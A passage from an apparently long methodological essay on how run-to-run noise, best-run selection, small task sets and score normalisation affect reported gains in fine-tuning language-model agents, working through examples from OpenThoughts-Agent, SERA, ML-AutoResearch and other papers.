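|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 35B | reasoning in Greek | 4.4 |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | 4B | mathematics, science, medicine, finance, code | mostly 1 to 3, at most 6.9 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7B | writing code | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32B | writing code | up to 0.5 |
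| Yu and colleagues | 35B | machine-learning projects (agentic) | 0.6 to 1.0 |

Only the last row is about agents, and its values are surprisingly low. Yu and colleagues scored each model on ten attempts at each of 25 tasks. If half of the variance came from differences between attempts at the same task, as it typically did for the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, evaluation noise alone would give a standard deviation of about 2 points at a success rate of 69%. The agents may have been unusually consistent, or the three results may have been close by chance, so I would not treat 0.6 points as the normal training noise of an agent.

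Their comparison does not depend on that figure. Their method beat ordinary RL by an average of 20.8 points on these tasks and 5.0 points on ten less familiar ones, and all three models trained with it beat all three trained with ordinary RL. Because all six models started from the same SFT checkpoint, this supports a claim about the training recipe only for the RL stage.

Large effects tend to hold when the seed changes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models with each recipe. A 1B Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, but fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially in every case. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL training, similarly accepts a single seed for measuring training speed, but not for a 2-point accuracy gain from RL.

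### The repeat runs of OpenThoughts-Agent

Gains of a few points are common in agent training, and the OpenThoughts-Agent project is one of the few to have checked how reliable its own gains are. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares three RL runs that start from the same 8B checkpoint and use the same training tasks. The runs differ in the step at which the model was saved or in the learning rate, as well as in seed, so they don't isolate the effect of the seed.

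| RL run | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | OpenThoughts-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 35.67 | 16.02 | 13.48 | 21.72 |
| Saved at another step | 35.67 | 19.30 | 8.61 | 21.19 |
| Other learning rate | 31.33 | 15.36 | 12.36 | 19.68 |

The averages span 2.0 points and have a standard deviation of 1.1. Evaluation noise could account for most of this spread. The published standard errors of the three benchmark scores imply that each average would have an error of about 0.9 points even if the models did not differ. When the project evaluated its main checkpoint twice, the results differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 points on one with only 50 tasks.

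Raoof and colleagues summarise the run-to-run variation as 2.0 points, slightly more than the 1.9 points between first and third place in their ranking of 8B models. The model trained with SFT and RL averages 27.9%, their best model trained with SFT alone averages 27.4%, and Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an earlier model trained on open data, averages 26.0%.

However, the two figures cover different benchmarks. The ranking averages seven: SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and five that the project set aside during development. The 2.0 points in the table above come from three benchmarks, including TBLite, which is not among the seven. The paper's appendix also gives ranges of 2.0 points for the five set-aside benchmarks and 1.6 points for the core ones. Neither range is for the seven-benchmark average, but that average's range is probably similar because it includes all five set-aside benchmarks.

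If the seven-benchmark average has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Two equally good recipes would produce models whose averages differ by at least 0.5 points about 70% of the time, and by at least 1.9 points about 18% of the time. The ranking is therefore almost no evidence that adding RL beats SFT on more data, and only weak evidence that either recipe beats Nemotron-Terminal's. The lead of nearly 18 points over the released Qwen3-8B is far too large for this variation to explain.

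The repeat runs support the claim that RL improved on the checkpoint it started from. That checkpoint averaged 15.1% on the three benchmarks in the table, and the three runs scored 6.6, 6.1 and 4.6 points higher.

The repeat runs also help interpret a comparison of eight sources of RL training tasks, for which the project trained one model per source. The best source averaged 21.7% and the next best 17.4%. Even the weakest repeat of the best source scored higher than that, at 19.7%. The other seven sources span 3.3 points. Seven runs of a single recipe with a standard deviation of 1.1 points would span about 2.9 points on average, so the order of those seven sources may be mostly chance.

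### Three training seeds in ML-AutoResearch

Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, measured a checkpoint's gain and a recipe's gain separately. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on recorded runs of GPT-5 doing synthetic machine-learning research tasks, then tested them on MLGym, a benchmark of 13 machine-learning research tasks. The gains below are relative increases in AUP, MLGym's summary score, because AUP is not a percentage of solved tasks.

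The paper's main result comes from one checkpoint of each size, evaluated with three seeds. AUP rose by 9.1% for the 8B model and 5.9% for the 14B model. Training each size with three seeds and evaluating each resulting model three times gave average gains of 4.4% for the 8B model and 4.0% for the 14B model, about half and two-thirds of the main result.

The main checkpoints may have scored well because of a lucky training run or lucky evaluations, since evaluation scores varied a lot. The averages over training seeds better estimate what someone else would get from the same recipe, but they are uncertain too. For the 8B model, AUP rose from 0.871 ± 0.012 to 0.910 ± 0.040. If the ± values are standard deviations over three results, as they are elsewhere in the paper, the gain is about 1.6 standard errors. The 14B gain is about 1.5 standard errors. Two positive results of that size make a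 real gain likely on average across the models, but they don't establish one for either model.

Cost is the usual reason for training only once. The checklist at the end of the same paper still describes repeated training as infeasible. Vattikonda and colleagues write that single-seed results are misleading, but that most labs can't afford sweeps over many seeds. The main RL run of OpenThoughts-Agent took about 46 hours on 24 GPUs, or about 1,100 GPU-hours, for one 8B model.

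### How much the best of several runs gains by luck

When a group does train several models, it may report only the best. Suppose $n$ runs are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, following a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With two runs, the higher score lies above their midpoint by half the distance between them. That distance averages $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, so the better run is expected to exceed the mean by $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or $0.56\,\sigma$. For any $n$, the expected best score is $\mu + c_n\sigma$, where

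$$c_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \; n\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. The integrand corresponds to the case where one of the $n$ runs scores $x$ and the other $n-1$ score less.

| Number of runs | Expected excess of the best | With a standard deviation of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
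| 2 | 0.56 SD | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 0.85 SD | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 SD | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 SD | 3.1 points |

A group that trains ten models and reports the best can thus expect an apparent gain of about 3 points from a recipe that has no effect. This selection bias is known as the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates it for leaderboards by repeatedly resampling the tasks and reranking the models.

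Part of the best run's lead can be real, because some seeds do produce better models. If training noise and evaluation noise are independent and normal, the share of the lead that persists on average in a new evaluation is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

If training noise and evaluation noise each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs scores about 2.2 points above the recipe's average. If that checkpoint were tested again, its lead would shrink to about 1.1 points. The original score therefore overstates the checkpoint's performance by about 1.1 points and the recipe's average performance by about 2.2 points.

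### Runs, checkpoints and harnesses

For their web agents, Vattikonda and colleagues averaged the top two of ten RL seeds. If all ten runs were equally good, the best two would be expected to score 1.54 and 1.00 standard deviations above the mean, or 1.27 on average. If the standard deviation between runs were 2 points, choosing the best two would add 2.5 points, about as much as RL added for Llama on WorkArena's held-out tasks.

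They did this to be fair to RL. The SFT run they started from was in the top 10% of their SFT runs, so they wanted RL results from about the same position. Their arithmetic is sound, since the 90th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. But the match is only approximate, because they ranked the SFT runs by average success over all of training, not by final score. They also calculated the published standard errors for each of the two seeds separately and then averaged them, so the errors don't include variation between seeds.

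Choosing among checkpoints of a single run creates the same bias. Suppose a run has ten saved checkpoints, each with a true pass@1 of 30% and each tested once on the same 100 tasks. If half of the variance lies within tasks, the scores have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, and the expected best score is 35%. Vattikonda and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging each checkpoint's score with its neighbours' before choosing. They used held-out goals to choose the checkpoint, so their scores on those goals are still somewhat inflated. Their scores on held-out tasks do not have this bias, because those tasks were not used in the choice.

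Raoof and colleagues warn against comparing RL checkpoints by the best of many evaluations, but their main tables report each model's score with its best harness on each benchmark. If two harnesses suit a model equally well and each score has an error of 2 points, taking the higher score adds an upward bias of 1.1 points on average. Averaging over seven benchmarks reduces the random error to about 0.8 points but does not reduce the bias, because every benchmark's score is biased upward. Much of the bias cancels when the two models being compared had the same choice of harnesses. It is also negligible when one harness is clearly better, as for Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench Verified.

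Choosing the baseline for its high score makes a false gain less likely. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) considers a developer who picks the highest-scoring model and later tests an update of it on the same tasks. The old model's score is probably inflated, which makes it harder for the update to beat. The paper proves that this procedure does not increase the rate of false upgrades if the developer fixed the candidate updates without looking at those tasks. This guarantee no longer holds if the developer also uses the tasks to pick the best of several updates.

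### Choosing on one set of tasks and scoring on another

A developer who trains ten models can reasonably ship the best one, since users will never use the other nine. An average over seeds includes those nine, so it does not describe the model that users get. However, the score used to choose the best run should not be reported as its performance, because part of its lead over the other runs is luck that will not carry over to users.

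Researchers can avoid inflating the best run's score by choosing the run on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the second score is an unbiased estimate of the chosen checkpoint's performance. It supports a claim about the training recipe only if the recipe is to train ten models and keep the best, which takes ten times as much training compute. A competing method should then get ten runs as well.

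*PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, saves a checkpoint after every RL update and scores them all on questions generated separately from the training data, with any overlap removed. It then evaluates the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the test benchmarks. In Claude Code's runs in *ParetoRSI-Gym*, the checkpoints that did best on a proxy measure scored 1.4 to 3.2 points higher on the five final benchmarks than the last checkpoints, so choosing checkpoints this way can find better models.

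The selection set has to be large enough to distinguish the candidates. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested a program that searches for better prompts and compares them on a small validation set. With 16 questions, the original prompt's score was off by −30 to +7 points. In three of ten searches, six to nine prompts tied for the top score, and the program kept the first one, the original prompt.

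Yu and colleagues avoided choosing a checkpoint by deciding beforehand to train for 100 updates and test the final model. This needs no extra tasks, but training may end after performance has dropped. In the main RL run of OpenThoughts-Agent, the average reward peaked at about 0.51 and then collapsed to about 0.13, and the project released a checkpoint from before the collapse. Training reward can reveal a collapse that large without using the test tasks.

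## What it means for a gain to fall within noise

Repeated runs, small task sets, training seeds and the choice of the best run can each shift a score by a few points. This suggests an argument against many published gains:

1. Agents' scores vary by chance.
2. Many reported gains are no larger than that variation.
3. Most reports do not measure the variation.
4. Those reports therefore do not establish their gains.

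Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times, which is enough to support the first premise. The next two premises cover a whole literature, and the evidence for them is thinner. The conclusion is also easy to overstate, because a gain can be real even if a report fails to establish it.

### A gain compared with its standard error

A gain is within noise if chance could easily produce a difference that large between two equally good models. By the usual convention, the gain is then smaller than 1.96 standard errors of the difference, so the 95% confidence interval for the true gain includes zero. If the claim is about a training recipe, the standard error has to include variation between training runs.

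The released model solved 24 of 100 tasks and the fine-tuned version solved 27, a gain of 3 points with a paired standard error of 3.3. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −3.5 to 9.5 points, so the result is compatible with a small loss, no change or a gain three times as large as the one observed. If gains and losses of every size had been equally plausible beforehand, the fine-tuned model would have an 82% chance of being better. A company that can use either model at the same cost should therefore pick the fine-tuned one, but a paper would need stronger evidence to claim that the training worked.

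Some papers compare a gain with the standard deviation of single runs instead. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, advises keeping the two apart. Only the standard error shrinks with more runs. If two models each have $n$ runs with standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

$$\mathrm{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If each model is run once, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is $1.4\,s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation across runs, and two equally good models will differ by more than one standard deviation nearly half the time. With ten runs each, the standard error falls to $0.45\,s$, so a gain of one standard deviation is 2.2 standard errors. *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (2026), which presents a method for shortening models' reasoning, calls its gains robust because they exceed the standard deviation on every benchmark.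 That rule is far too lenient for single runs and becomes too strict when scores are averaged over many runs.

### How large reported gains are

In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to repair code, using SFT on recorded runs of stronger models, and scored each of 78 experimental conditions three times. The standard deviations ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 points, with a median of 1.2. The paper states that improvements in coding-agent research are typically 1 to 3 points and that many published gains lie within one standard deviation of run-to-run noise, but it does not count published gains to support this.

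The difference between two single runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.2$, or 1.7 points, so a gain has to exceed 3.3 points to be significant. By that measure, every gain of 1 to 3 points between single runs is within noise, as the statement claims. Taken literally, though, the statement fits their own figures poorly, because only the smallest gains in that range are below 1.2 points.

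The true standard deviation is probably a little higher than 1.2. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is more often too low than too high, and the median of many such estimates is about 83% of the true value. A median of 1.2 therefore suggests a true value of about 1.4, close to the median of 1.5 that Bjarnason and colleagues found with ten runs.

Shen and colleagues judge their results by a signal-to-noise ratio, the difference between two methods divided by the standard deviation between runs. They distrust results with a ratio below 1, call those between 1 and 2 borderline, and consider an effect likely above 2. One comparison used the same teacher model and number of training examples as SWE-smith, an earlier method of generating data. Their model solved 30.0% of the tasks and the SWE-smith model solved 25.3%, for a ratio of 4.4. They have low confidence in their finding that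 a model specialised in one codebase matches its teacher, because the ratio was only 1.4.

A ratio of 2 does not correspond to a fixed strength of evidence, because it leaves out the number of runs. To convert it into standard errors, multiply it by $\sqrt{n/2}$. A ratio of 2 is 1.4 standard errors with one run of each method, 2.4 with three and 4.5 with ten. (*MARO* (2026) describes a ratio with the same name, by Heineman and colleagues, that rates benchmarks instead of gains. It compares how well a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones with how much its scores vary between training checkpoints.)

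An experiment in *SERA* shows how a single run can mislead. Some training records were too long for the model's 32,000-token context, so the researchers truncated them and compared models trained on records that kept different shares of their steps. With two seeds, records that kept about 95% of their steps produced the best model. With the third seed, 92% was best and 95% scored 2.2 points lower. Researchers who had run only the third seed would have chosen 92%. The reversal is not evidence that 95% is the wrong choice, because even if 95% were truly better by 1 point, a single pair of runs would still favour 92% more than a quarter of the time.

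Gains over a released model are often much larger than 3 points. *ReTerm* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B for command-line work and reports gains of 16.4 points on OpenThoughts-TBLite, 14.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 13.2 on SWE-bench Verified. Even if each score came from one run and the models' errors were independent, the gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would be about four standard errors. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 would be only 2.2 standard errors, because that benchmark has 89 tasks. In the OpenThoughts-Agent results, the lead over the released Qwen3-8B is nearly 18 points, but the project's two best recipes are only half a point apart. Reported gains therefore fall within noise more often in comparisons between similar recipes, or between settings of one recipe, than in comparisons with the released model.

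### A re-evaluation of small reasoning models

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) checked published gains by rerunning the models under the same conditions. Their study covers mathematics, not agents. Several of the models were trained with RL from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained to imitate the reasoning of a much larger one. They conclude that most of this RL produced no meaningful improvement, with DeepScaleR as the exception.

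One of the tests was AIME'24, which has 30 competition problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The starting model averaged 28.7% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The table compares four of the gains with that standard deviation and with the standard error of the difference, calculated from the published spreads.

| Model after RL | Score on AIME'24 | Gain in points | Gain in standard deviations | Gain in standard errors |
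|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 7.6 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 8.3 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

The gains that Hochlehnert and colleagues report are averages over ten runs, but their summary figure compares them with the range of the starting model's single runs, which vary much more than averages do. From this comparison, they infer that the methods do not significantly outperform the starting model. Judged by the standard error, STILL-3 and FastCuRL also did better than the starting model on these 30 problems.

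It is less clear whether these models are better at mathematics. On AIME'25, a newer set of problems, STILL-3 gained 1.7 points, or 0.7 standard errors, and FastCuRL gained 4.7 points, or 2.3 standard errors. DeepScaleR still gained 8.0 points. The researchers suspect that some recipes were overfitted to the older problems. The standard errors also cover only the variation between runs, not the uncertainty from using a small sample of 30 problems.

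SFT produced larger gains in the same study, and they held up. OpenThinker, trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 30.5% on AIME'24, up from the original model's 12.3%, and 26.0% on AIME'25, up from 7.3%.

A gain can also disappear for reasons other than noise. The reported gains for the Open-RS models were 10–15%, but the re-evaluation found no significant gain. The original AIME'24 scores averaged 32 attempts per problem, which would reduce a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs to about 1. Differences in settings, a weak baseline or the choice of a lucky checkpoint are therefore more likely explanations than noise between runs. Hardware may have contributed too, since moving one Open-RS model between computing clusters changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points. Repeated runs on one cluster would not reveal this variation.

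### How often reports measure the variation

Ortin writes that researchers commonly evaluate software agents with a single run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues say the same and add that papers rarely report the number of runs behind a score. Neither counted how many papers do this. Moghadasi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers on how much they disclose about other things, such as the harness, the settings and the cost. The eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and the four on benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. This evidence is indirect, but it makes it plausible that papers on agents also report little about variation.

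Cost is one reason a paper may not report error bars. The checklist at the end of *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) is marked "No" for error bars because repeating its 30-problem test would have been too expensive. Mathematics problems are cheaper to repeat than agent tasks, and researchers do repeat them. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the number of attempts behind the original AIME'24 score for 20 models, and 17 of those scores used between 4 and 64 attempts per problem. Averaging over attempts reduces the noise, but a reader still needs the spread to know how much remains.

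Most agent reports probably don't measure the variation, but this claim rests on the impressions of people who read many papers. The missing measurement also matters less for large gains. A gain of 15 points on 500 tasks is well outside evaluation noise even if nobody measured the variation. The argument's conclusion applies to reports with small gains and unknown variation, though the training may still have had an effect in those cases. Even if many reports have small gains and most don't measure the variation, we can't infer how many have both problems.

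### How many runs a small gain needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of runs needed to reach that power follows from the standard error of the difference, $s\sqrt{2/n}$.

The usual test calls a gain significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gain $d$ were exactly that large, the observed gain would fall short about half the time. For the observed gain to pass 80% of the time, $d$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Setting $d = (1.96 + 0.84)\,s\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of runs of each model:

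$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2}$$

Shen and colleagues use a simpler rule, $n \approx (2s/d)^2$, which requires the gain to be twice the standard error of one average. For a gain of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1.2, their rule gives 6 runs and the power formula gives 23.

| What the calculation requires | Runs of each model |
|---|---|
| The gain is two standard errors, counting noise in only one model | 6 |
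| The gain is two standard errors, counting noise in the baseline too | 12 |
| A real gain of 1 point has an 80% chance of being significant | 23 |

The simpler rule would describe the noise correctly if the baseline's average were known exactly, for instance from a very large number of runs. Even then, it would miss about half of the real gains of the size it was meant to detect. With six runs of each model, the chance of detecting a real 1-point gain is 30%. The table in *SERA* lists about 15 runs for a 1-point gain, which does not follow from the formula beside it. With a standard deviation of 1.4, the likelier value, the power formula gives 31 runs.

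Bjarnason and colleagues use the power formula to calculate how many runs are needed to detect a gain. At their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, it gives 35.3 runs for a 1-point gain and 8.8 for a 2-point gain, which they round up to 36 and 9. They used about 3,500 GPU-hours for 80 passes over SWE-bench Verified with two 32B models, or about 44 per pass. At that rate, testing two such models 36 times each would take over 3,100 GPU-hours, and testing them 9 times each would take nearly 800.

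The formula assumes that the standard deviation $s$ is known. Researchers who estimate it from the same few runs need somewhat more runs. When they compare two training recipes, $s$ must include training noise and $n$ must be the number of trained models.

### Why significant gains from few runs are too large

Using too few runs hides some real gains and exaggerates the ones that pass the significance test. When the standard error is large, only an unusually lucky result can be significant. The table assumes a true gain of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs.

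| Runs of each model | Smallest significant gain | Chance of a significant gain | Average significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 points | 9% | 4.1 points |
| 3 | 1.9 points | 17% | 2.4 points |
| 6 | 1.4 points | 30% | 1.8 points |
| 23 | 0.7 points | 81% | 1.1 points |

With one run of each model, a gain must be at least 3.3 times the true gain to be significant, and significant gains average about four times the true gain. Reporting the best of several training runs inflates gains in the same way, except that here results are selected for significance. If researchers publish only significant gains, most published gains can be too large even if every test is correct. A group that repeats one of these comparisons should expect a smaller gain than the published one and plan enough runs to detect it.

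### Several benchmarks at once

Each additional benchmark is another chance for a false positive. If fine-tuning had no effect and a paper tested it on ten independent benchmarks at the 5% level, at least one difference would be significant 40% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{10}$). Half of these false positives would be losses, so the chance of at least one false gain is 22%. If a paper leads with its one significant gain out of ten, that gain is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning helped.

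Bjarnason and colleagues encountered a small example of the problem in their power analysis when they tested whether scores were normally distributed in each of their 12 configurations. One configuration failed, with a p-value of 0.016. With 12 tests, at least one would fall below 0.05 by chance 46% of the time even if every distribution were normal, so the failure is no cause for concern.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With five benchmarks, the gain on each must be significant at the 1% level. Detecting a 1-point gain when the standard deviation is 1.5 points then takes 53 runs per model instead of 36. The same correction applies when researchers try several prompts, harnesses or measures of success on one benchmark.

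Supporters of a method can object that judging each benchmark separately ignores consistent gains across benchmarks. Suppose a fine-tuned model gains 1 point on each of ten benchmarks, and each gain has a standard error of 1.5 points. Each gain is within noise, but if the errors are independent, the average gain has a standard error of $1.5/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.47 points, which puts it 2.1 standard errors above zero. And if each benchmark were equally likely to favour either model, all ten would favour the fine-tuned one only about once in a thousand times.

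The objection is right when the errors really are independent and the paper reports every benchmark it tried. One trained model tested ten times does not meet the first condition for a claim about a recipe, because a lucky training run can raise all ten scores together. Suppose this shared luck has a standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{shared}}$ and each benchmark adds an independent error $\sigma_{\text{ind}}$. The average over $m$ benchmarks then has the standard error

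$$\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ind}}^2}{m}}$$

With 1 point of shared luck, the standard error of the average gain in the example rises from 0.47 to 1.1 points, and the gain is within noise again. Adding benchmarks cannot bring the standard error below 1 point. Ten small gains by one checkpoint are good evidence that this checkpoint is better than the released model, but weak evidence for the recipe. A badly configured baseline also produces very consistent gains, because all of its scores are too low. Small gains by different groups, with different starting models and harnesses, are much stronger evidence for the recipe, provided that groups that found no gain also publish.

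### Claims that nothing was lost

Some papers claim that a score did not change. Garg, Nitin and Huang, in *Terminus-4B* (2026), fine-tuned a 4B Qwen3 model to run builds and tests for a coding agent. The main agent, a much larger model such as Claude Opus 4.6, gets back a short summary instead of having to read the full output. According to the paper, this saves up to about 30% of the main agent's tokens with "no impact to agent performance".

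A large saving in tokens can clearly exceed the noise, but showing that success rates did not change requires different evidence. The paper reports that all configurations stayed close to the baseline success rate of 30% on about 731 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a multilingual set of coding tasks. Failing to find a difference does not show that none exists, because a test with few tasks will usually miss it.

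An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first states a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then has to show that the true difference lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. At the 5% level, this means that the whole 90% confidence interval must lie within the margin. If only a loss would matter, a non-inferiority test is enough. It requires the observed difference $\hat{d}$ to satisfy

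$$\hat{d} - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} > -\Delta$$

Garg and colleagues state no margin. Suppose that the agents with and without the small model each solved exactly 30% of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in one run. The unpaired standard error of the difference would be 2.4 points, so the result would rule out a loss of more than 3.9 points but not a loss of 3. A paired comparison might lower that limit to about 2.8 points. On the paper's other benchmark, 150 issues from C# projects, identical scores of 46% would not rule out a loss of up to 9.5 points, or about 6.7 with pairing. Whether a 3-point loss on SWE-Bench Pro would matter depends on the user, who would lose one in ten of the solved tasks but use about 13% fewer large-model tokens.

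Success rates may also be a poor measure of the small model's quality, because the main agent apparently made up for bad summaries by doing the work itself. The untrained 4B model did not noticeably lower success rates either, but the main agent ran its own terminal command after more than a quarter of that model's answers, compared with 14% of the trained model's. Without its terminal, the main agent solved between 44% and 48% of the C# issues, depending on the helper model. A difference of six tasks is not enough evidence to rank the helpers or to conclude that they are equally good.

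Shen and colleagues make a similar inference about training data. They compared four levels of checking, from unverified records to records whose code changes fully reproduced a reference. A test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.066, and they conclude that partial checking works as well as full checking. But the test had only three scores for each level, and the scores differed by up to 2.9 points. The test could easily have missed a 2-point difference, which is as large as many gains that papers in this field report.

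Demonstrating equivalence takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point loss when there is truly no difference, two agents that solve 30% of their tasks would need about 6,500 tasks in an unpaired comparison with one run each:

$$N = \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.02^2} \approx 6{,}500$$

Pairing might halve that number, and repeated runs would lower it further. A single run of each agent on 731 tasks can support a more modest claim, such as that the helper saves tokens and probably lowers the success rate by no more than 3 or 4 points.

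## What normalised scores repair and what they distort

Papers that test models on several benchmarks usually average the percentage scores. The benchmarks on which the models' scores differ most then largely determine how the models rank.

Raoof and colleagues faced this problem when they compared 95 sources of training tasks for OpenThoughts-Agent. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 recorded runs from each source and tested each model on three benchmarks. Scores ranged from 0% to 32.3% on their 100 SWE-bench tasks, but only from 0.4% to 10.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The four sources with the highest raw averages all consist of code-repair tasks.

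The researchers instead ranked the sources by z-score, which is the number of standard deviations a score lies above or below the candidates' average on each benchmark. This makes a point on Terminal-Bench count about three times as much as a point on SWE-bench. In this ranking, two collections of questions from Stack Exchange websites replaced two code-repair sources in the top four. One of them, SuperUser, produced the highest Terminal-Bench score of all 95 sources but ranked seventh by raw average. The project based its training data on the new top four, so the choice of normalisation affected the models it released.

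### Five formulas applied to one gain

Let $s$ be a model's score in percent, $b$ the baseline and $r$ a reference score, such as that of a much stronger model. For z-scores, let $m$ and $d$ be the mean and standard deviation of all the candidates' scores on the benchmark. For example, OpenThoughts-Agent's 8B model, trained with SFT and RL, scores 13.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The released Qwen3-8B scores 1.5% in the same harness and 2.2% in its best harness. The reference score is 46.1%, from GLM-5, a much larger model.

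| Score | Formula | With a baseline of 1.5% | With a baseline of 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to baseline | $s/b$ | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Share of the remaining gap closed | $(s-b)/(100-b)$ | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Position between baseline and reference | $(s-b)/(r-b)$ | 26.9% | 25.7% |
| z-score across candidates | $(s-m)/d$ | uses no baseline | uses no baseline |
| Gain in standard errors | $(s-b)/\mathrm{SE}$ | 7.7 | 7.1 |

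The first four describe the size of a gain or the position of a score, while the last describes the strength of the evidence. The last can be large even for a tiny gain if the benchmark has enough tasks. If two models each solve about half of their tasks, a 1-point gain on 20,000 tasks is 2 standard errors, while a 10-point gain on 100 tasks is only 1.4.

### Ratios and remaining gaps

Changing the baseline by 0.7 points turns a ninefold improvement into a sixfold one, although the gain in points only falls from 12.0 to 11.3. Baselines near zero are common for small models, partly because of trouble with the harness, so ratios are least stable where they look most impressive. The approximate error of a ratio follows from the relative errors of the two scores:

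$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}_{\text{ratio}}}{\text{ratio}} \approx \sqrt{\left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}_b}{b}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}_s}{s}\right)^2}$$

The baseline score of 1.5% has a published standard error of 0.4 points, or 27% of the score. The trained model's standard error is 1.5 points, or 11% of its score. The ratio of the trained model's score to the baseline is therefore 9.0 with a standard error of about 2.6, and most of that error comes from the baseline.

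*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of "up to 156%" for a fine-tuned 4B model at Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. That could mean a rise from 2 points to 5.1, or from 5 to 12.8. "Up to" also means that this is the largest gain, which tends to come from the setting with the weakest baseline. The paper also reports that the fine-tuned model comes within 3 points of o4-mini, a strong proprietary model, which is easier to interpret.

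The share of the remaining gap has the opposite weakness, because its denominator, the distance from the baseline to 100%, shrinks as the baseline rises. A rise from 96% to 98% closes half of the gap, as does a rise from 20% to 60%. On 100 tasks, the first rise is a difference of two tasks, and its unpaired standard error is about 60% of the four-point gap.

The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. Terminal-Bench 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 to correct defects such as checkers that did not match the instructions. If a tenth of a benchmark's tasks cannot be solved, a model that goes from 80% to 85% has made half of the improvement still possible, but the formula gives a quarter.

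For multiple-choice tests, *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) uses random guessing as the baseline and sets any negative result to zero. This clipping biases scores slightly upward. If a model guesses at random and its score has a standard error of 2 points, its average after clipping is 0.8 points above chance.

### Choosing the reference

A scale that sets the baseline to 0 and the reference to 1 avoids both problems if the two points are far enough apart, but its scores depend on the reference. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this scale for its averages and describes replacing the reference with stronger models during development. If the baseline is 20% and a model scores 40%, raising the reference from 60% to 80% lowers the model's normalised score from 0.50 to 0.33, although the model has not changed. The report therefore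 warns that averages are comparable only when they use the same references.

The maximum score on a benchmark is sometimes unknown. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents learn from experience in unfamiliar games, divides scores by a reference for each game and labels each reference as exact, partial or estimated. For the game Catnip, the reference of 320 is an estimate. If the true maximum were 400, an agent with 160 points would get a normalised score of 50% but would have reached only 40% of the maximum.

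*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) provides two harder cases. Its coding agents attempted four scientific tasks, each with a published specialist model that the agent could find and run. The baseline is the score the agent's language model gets when it answers alone, and the reference is the specialist model's score.

On 152 astronomy questions, the language model alone was right 96.7% of the time and the specialist only 67.1%. The agents should have ignored the specialist, but 99.8% of runs used it, and their average score was 68.5%. The formula would give

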